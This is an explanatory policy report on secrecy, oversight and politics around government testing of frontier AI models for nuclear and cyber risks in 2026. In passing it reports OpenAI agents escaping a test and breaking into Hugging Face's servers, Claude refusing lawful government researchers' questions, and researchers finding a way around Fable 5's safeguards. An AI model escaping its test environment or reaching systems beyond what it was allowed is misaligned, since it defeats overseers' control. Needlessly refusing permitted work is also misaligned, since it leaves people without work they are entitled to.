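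A fact about warhead design may need to stay secret for decades, whereas a weakness in ChatGPT is dangerous only until OpenAI fixes it. Computer-security researchers routinely wait a few months before publishing a flaw they have found. The same practice could work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

The main argument against secrecy is that it keeps other people from finding mistakes. SecureBio and RAND found the models' bad advice in the trial by Hong and colleagues only because the trial team let them study the conversations. Only people with clearances and a need to know can check a classified evaluation this way, and they may all work for the same agency.

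OpenAI recently disclosed an alarming incident quickly. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over government secrecy, points out that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. On the same day, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI had invited them, so it still decided who could look. Because the incident involved no warhead designs, it is a better model for testing in cybersecurity, and perhaps in biology, than for NNSA's work.

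### Criticism of the 2026 order

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of AI models' hacking ability. Two weeks later, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, criticized the order's secrecy in a Tech Policy Press article, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026). Hickok objected that the order required no unclassified summary for Congress, gave no role to the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), and left the public unable to get the benchmark or the results through freedom-of-information requests.

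She concedes that the government has a reason to classify the benchmark, since foreign hackers could otherwise work out what attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the whole process becomes secret too. When the government assesses drugs or cars for safety, she argues, it publishes criteria or leaves records that courts and independent experts can eventually review.

Her strongest point is about the missing summary. The audit office can examine federal programmes without an invitation from the President, although it has difficulty examining an intelligence agency such as the NSA. The Freedom of Information Act also applies whether or not an order mentions it. But if the agencies don't write an official summary, nobody else can easily supply one.

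CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that a company took part. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive".

Unclassified work has also suffered. Hickok cites news reports that the administration, within days of the order, asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Outsiders had been able to compare CAISI's published evaluations with a developer's own system card.

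### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the review framework, the names of its participants and its legal basis. On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. In its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed the same day, it asked the court to make the agencies process the request faster than usual.

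Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for classified information. The order classifies the benchmark but doesn't describe the framework for working with developers as classified. A White House official reportedly told journalists in August that unclassified documents were not necessarily for everyone. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee rules it hasn't seen, and that a company shut out of early access can't learn why. It also worries that, because each new model goes through the process, a document released after an ordinary lawsuit may describe reviews that are long over.

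Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models. It objects to the executive branch deciding who may release a product, and who may use it early, by rules that nobody outside the branch can read.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The most detailed account comes from a small news site. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and was withholding every page. It supplied an index that describes the records without revealing them:

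- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government claims exemptions for national security, for information covered by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and for internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the record that the government cites on legal authority. It claims the exemption for deliberations and legal advice.
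- The other 28 records are emails and one letter telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may have early access to a model. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists.

The national-security exemption covers information that officials have properly classified. This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August. However, parts of the framework might be classified, and officials can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it. A judge could order the government to explain. No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions as of December 2026.

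If Protect Democracy wins its lawsuit, the public could find out whether the framework covers anything besides hacking. The public would learn nothing about the tests of Claude, because neither the Department of Energy nor NNSA is a defendant. Someone else could ask NNSA for its agreement with Anthropic. Restricted Data would be exempt from disclosure, but the dates and payments might not be.

A Freedom of Information Act request could take months to answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. Anthropic releases models often enough that an answer about one could easily arrive after several successors are out.

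### Outside assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres check the government's cyber assessments. Besides the two university centres mentioned earlier, it suggested centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, non-profits that work for the government. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

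Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud-computing services. It accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but expects this to be manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Finding the time may be harder than finding the money, because the government has a model for up to 30 days under the order, and an assessor that started after the NSA had finished would have only the remaining days.

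Under this plan, if the government named the assessor, an outsider could verify that someone other than the NSA had examined the assessment, but could not see the result. The assessor would be independent of the developers but not of the Department of Defense, which sponsors these centres and contains the NSA.

The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital or power company that the government had turned down could then check whether it met them and complain if it did. Publishing the criteria would take little work beyond writing them.

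NNSA could adapt the Federation's proposal, which concerns hacking. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's work on warheads, and one could repeat a sample of the questions the other had put to a chatbot. This would take more hours from specialists who are already scarce. Both laboratories also answer to NNSA, so the repeat would not give sceptics a fully independent check.

### Auditors with clearances

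The external auditors promised in the White House accord are to check each company's internal controls. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says these controls are meant to track how models behave in relation to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Its list does not include nuclear weapons. Under the accord, each company's board committee is responsible for enforcing any repairs.

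The firm doesn't mention any duty to publish the audits. But the companies agreed to announce, by the end of December, a process for putting the internal controls in place, according to a White House statement carried by CNA. That should let outsiders see what each company plans to check, but not what the audits find.

An auditor with a Q clearance and a government-approved need to know could compare NNSA's findings with what a developer tells the public. Anthropic has said that it took outside groups' results on Mythos Preview into account, but readers currently cannot verify this. A cleared auditor could confirm that NNSA had tested a named version before its release and that the company had acted on NNSA's advice, without describing that advice.

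Somebody would have to pay for the auditor, the security clearance and a secure place to work. If the developer pays, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The Government Accountability Office has no such reason, and it already audits NNSA. But its audits can take many months, so it is better suited to assessing whether NNSA's testing programme works than to checking each new model.

### Unclassified summaries

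A short public summary would be the easiest remedy. De Mooy argues that the government could keep the technical details of its cyber benchmark classified and still state which kinds of capability bring a model under review, how much evidence officials require and how the NSA's director decides. A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

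NNSA could do something similar for its tests of Claude. A summary might give the version tested, the dates, whether the safeguards were on, how many specialists took part, and how many conversations they had. OpenAI published most of these facts about its unclassified nuclear tests of o1, along with the number of conversations at each level of risk, and nobody could build a weapon from them. With the same facts from NNSA, an outsider could check whether the test came before the release and whether a system card described the right model, but would still have to take the test's conclusions on trust.

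Each summary would need a classification review, which takes staff time. A harder problem is that a missing summary could point readers to a dangerous model. If NNSA tested ten models and published reassuring summaries of nine, anyone looking for help with a weapon would know to try the tenth. NNSA could avoid this by publishing the same basic facts about every model on a fixed schedule and withholding the verdict until the developer had dealt with any problem.

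## When the developer is also the government's supplier or opponent

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested their models with the Department of Energy before supplying it on a large scale. OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Venado supercomputer six months after it announced its study with Los Alamos. Lawrence Livermore opened Claude to its whole staff in July 2025, fifteen months after NNSA began testing it. The government was then evaluating products that its own scientists had started to use. In February 2026, the government also entered a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. The President's response covered every federal agency, although the dispute had nothing to do with NNSA's tests.

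### What the companies supply

OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado. OpenAI estimated that the laboratories host about 15,000 scientists, which is the number of possible users rather than actual ones.

Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian or defensive, such as treating disease, protecting the power grid and detecting biological threats. It treated nuclear security separately, promising "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI gave no criteria for the review and didn't say whether the company or the laboratories would make the final decision.

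At Livermore, Anthropic made Claude available to about 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff for work that includes nuclear deterrence research. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an Office of Science lab, also uses Claude, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*.

Anthropic later joined the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's initiative to speed up science with AI. Anthropic hopes to give the department's researchers Claude and a team of engineers, who would build AI agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. The work could reach all 17 national laboratories, as Google DeepMind's research tools already do. But much of Anthropic's announcement concerns "potential future arrangements", so it is better evidence of the company's plans than of its completed work.

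In the announcement, Anthropic presented two past projects with the department as parts of one partnership, although the nuclear classifier is a safeguard and the Livermore rollout is a supply arrangement. OpenAI did much the same in January 2025, when it described the Venado agreement as building on its "successful earlier collaboration" with Los Alamos on biological risk. The Los Alamos scientists did not release their paper until more than ten months later.

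In July 2025 the Department of Defense also awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each, Salem reported. All four have testing agreements with CAISI, so the government buys from at least four of the five companies whose models it tests under those agreements.

### How supply can help or harm a test

A company that does classified work for the government already has much of what a classified test requires. OpenAI employs researchers with security clearances, and its models run on a classified machine that weapons scientists use. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, states that the company has a facility clearance, which allows it to do classified work, and that many of its employees have personal clearances. NNSA could explain to a cleared employee why a model's answer was dangerous,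 if officials accepted that the employee needed to know.

Regular use also teaches scientists how to get good results from a model. A weapons specialist who has used a chatbot every day for a year should ask it better questions than NNSA's testers probably did in 2024.

Supplying the government has these advantages, but neither company needed a supply agreement to start testing. OpenAI expected the Venado agreement to lead to more joint safety work, including on nuclear risks, but does not appear to have announced any nuclear tests with the laboratories since. The version of a model that a government customer knows may also be the wrong one to test. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, built for national-security agencies, refuse less often than the public version, for example when someone asks for help with classified documents. Experience with them is therefore a poor guide to what a member of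 the public could get from the public version.

The main argument against the ties is that a laboratory that relies on a model may be reluctant to call it dangerous. A serious finding could delay the next version or restrict the one the laboratory's scientists are using. There is no public evidence that this has affected a result at Los Alamos or NNSA, and the people who judge answers about warheads need not be the people who choose the laboratory's software. But dependence can affect how officials deal with a supplier. In February 2026, an official told Axios "we need them and we need them now" to explain why the Department of Defense was still talking to Anthropic despite their quarrel.

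Supplying the government can also put pressure on the developer. A weapons laboratory is the customer whose ordinary work most resembles what Anthropic designed the nuclear classifier to catch. To serve such a customer well, a developer probably has to loosen some of its safeguards, and then has to prevent everyone else from using the looser version.

### Private companies and sensitive data

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who doubts that the nuclear classifier is useful, also objects to the partnerships. She worries that they give companies that face very little regulation access to some of the government's most sensitive data (Gault, *Anthropic Has a Plan*, WIRED, 2025).

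The companies respond that the government vets them and controls what they see. OpenAI pointed to its researchers with security clearances and the review of nuclear uses. Anthropic told the court that officials had repeatedly approved its security, and that nobody in government had raised a concern about it as a supplier before February 2026. When NNSA tested Claude, it gave Anthropic only general results and a list of warning signs. If both sides kept to this arrangement, the testing gave Anthropic very little of the information that concerns Khlaaf.

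Her objection is stronger when the developer is a supplier. Under the Genesis Mission, Anthropic wants Claude to draw on fifty years of the department's research, and wants its engineers to work closely with the scientists. The company plans to use what it learns to develop its AI tools. None of this has to involve classified information, but it would bring the company much closer to the laboratories' work than a test would. Clearances also only partly answer a complaint about regulation, because they require people to keep secrets but give no agency a say in how a company trains its models or whom it sells them to.

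The government's lawyers have since made a related argument in court, claiming that Anthropic might keep hidden access to its models after agencies had installed them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that the judge found Anthropic had no such access.

### The break of February 2026

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025 with a negotiation over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Department of Defense wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to Salem, the Washington Post reported that the argument reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. The dispute therefore involved nuclear weapons, but not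 what Claude might teach someone about building them.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5.01 p.m. that Friday to comply. If he refused, the department would either compel Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, or declare the company a "supply chain risk". Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

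About an hour before the deadline, President Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same afternoon and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The weapons laboratories do some work for the Department of Defense, so Hegseth's statement, read literally, could have stopped their contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. The formal notice was narrower. Amodei said it applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

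Other agencies followed quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, ended its agreement with Anthropic, and the Treasury said it would stop using Claude. Within hours of the break, Scientific American reported, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. OpenAI later amended the deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

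### What happened to NNSA's tests

NNSA's March statement about the Department of Energy's review of its Anthropic contracts didn't mention testing. Read literally, the President's order covered testing, because nobody can test Claude without using it. But an official could also have decided that the order applied only to relying on a product, not to checking it for danger.

The public evidence is limited and mixed. The department said it was acting "as directed by President Trump", and on 9 March Anthropic sued the department, the Secretary of Energy and more than a dozen other agencies. These are poor conditions for joint work, but Anthropic told the court that its employees' clearances were still in place, and in April it reported that unnamed government organisations had tested Claude Mythos Preview for several dangers, including nuclear ones.

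Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced that the nuclear tests stopped, paused or resumed, so as of December 2026, outsiders can't tell whether NNSA still tests Claude. If NNSA stopped testing for the six months between the President's order and the end of August, it missed Anthropic's releases of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, and Opus 5.

Anthropic used the partnership as evidence in the lawsuit, citing the 2024 test of Claude in a Top Secret environment to show that the government had trusted the company. This was a fair point, but it gives officials a reason to be cautious in future, because a company whose model an agency agrees to test may later cite that test against the government.

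### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company had to challenge the exclusions in separate courts. Bloomberg's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026) reported that Justice Department lawyers argued in the California case that Anthropic's terms of service had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch". Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. Federal employees, including some at the health department, then got their Claude accounts back, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*.

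Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, six months after the President's order. She accepted that the Department of Defense could choose its own suppliers, but found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company proper notice. She didn't believe officials really feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply Claude, and the government was still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company.

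The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the other case on 25 September and upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second law, FASCSA, covers "any person". The majority therefore held that the government didn't have to show hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. (DOW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The dissenting judge thought FASCSA required malice too.

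Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence against Anthropic included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved such problems, but the court still counted them against the company, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also thought that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could interfere with military operations, even if the company could not alter the model after delivery.

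In a weapons-relevant evaluation, a refusal usually counts in a model's favour, but in this case refusals helped to justify excluding the model's developer from defence contracts. Both judgements can be right, because refusing a terrorist is different from refusing a government researcher with a lawful task. But a developer that wants to sell to the government now has a stronger reason to make its models refuse less, at least for official users.

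| Measure | What it covers | Position in December 2026 | Effect on NNSA's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President's order of 27 February | All federal use of Anthropic's technology | The California injunction appears to stop agencies from enforcing it | Direct, if testing counts as use |
| First designation, under a military purchasing law | Purchases for the Department of Defense's national-security systems | Permanently blocked | None directly |
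| Second designation, under the 2018 supply-chain law | Department of Defense contracts | Upheld, though Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case | None directly, but it could affect a laboratory's work for the Department of Defense |

The last row places few limits on NNSA because NNSA is part of the Department of Energy. Even Department of Defense contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

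On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request yet.

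### Mythos and the June directive

Intelligence agencies were working with Anthropic while the lawsuits went on. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the agencies had used Mythos to test highly sensitive government computer systems, and that the model had found weaknesses within hours. The work was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme with other companies to secure critical software.

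Senator Mark Warner had already told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, attributing this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The official made the narrower claim that the model had identified weaknesses but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The official's version is safer to rely on, since Warner was repeating what someone else had told him.

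These were mainly tests of the government's defences, though they also gave the agencies first-hand evidence of what Mythos could do. If Warner named his source correctly, the head of a Department of Defense agency was following work with a product the department had declared a supply-chain risk.

On 12 June, the day after the hearing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei about two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model outside the United States, or to any foreign national inside it. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

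Anthropic said in a blog post quoted by Newsday (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them discover and potentially exploit software flaws. An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists wrote to the administration in protest, arguing that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the directive took a useful tool away from defenders.

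CAISI is also part of the Department of Commerce, so the same department was both Anthropic's testing partner and its regulator. It restricted Anthropic's models in response to another company's report. The directive also covered foreign governments, so the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier Claude models, would presumably have needed a licence to examine these two.

The restrictions ended on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations. Officials blamed their counterparts for the episode. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said "our hands were tied", and sources described a blunt measure that the government had put together in a hurry amid personality clashes. Also in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's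 request.

### What would protect the testing

The government kept working with Anthropic in 2026 where it had an urgent use for the company's models. Officials wanted Mythos to find security holes in their own networks before foreign hackers did. NNSA's tests offer no such immediate benefit. Tests that go well produce a reassuring report that almost nobody can read, so they are easier to drop in a political dispute. A developer can also withdraw from voluntary tests. Anthropic does not appear to have done so, although it could have used withdrawal to put pressure on the government.

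A law like the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would give the strongest protection. It would have to bind the government as firmly as the developers, because the government broke off relations in February 2026. It should also specify that excluding a company from federal contracts doesn't stop the testing of its models. Otherwise, officials could be required by one law to test Claude while another seemed to bar it from government facilities.

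A separate testing agreement would be quicker because it needs no new law. If NNSA bought nothing under the agreement, a law about government supply chains would be hard to apply to it. The agreement could also require several months' notice and let the testers finish any evaluation already under way. But it would have been weak protection against the President's order, which covered all use of Anthropic's technology, or the department's review, which covered every contract.

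The third possibility is to give the testing to an agency that buys nothing from the developer. This would remove the suspicion that a customer is judging its own supplier, but it would not keep the tests out of politics, as CAISI's position in June showed. CAISI evaluates models, but it answers to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the letter to Amodei.

A new agency could not easily replace NNSA and the weapons laboratories in testing AI models for nuclear risks. But NNSA could separate its roles as tester and customer by giving the tests their own budget and staff, who would have no say in which AI tools the laboratories use. It could also send each model to a laboratory that doesn't depend on that model. This might work for Claude, but it would be difficult for OpenAI's models because scientists from all three weapons laboratories share them on Venado.
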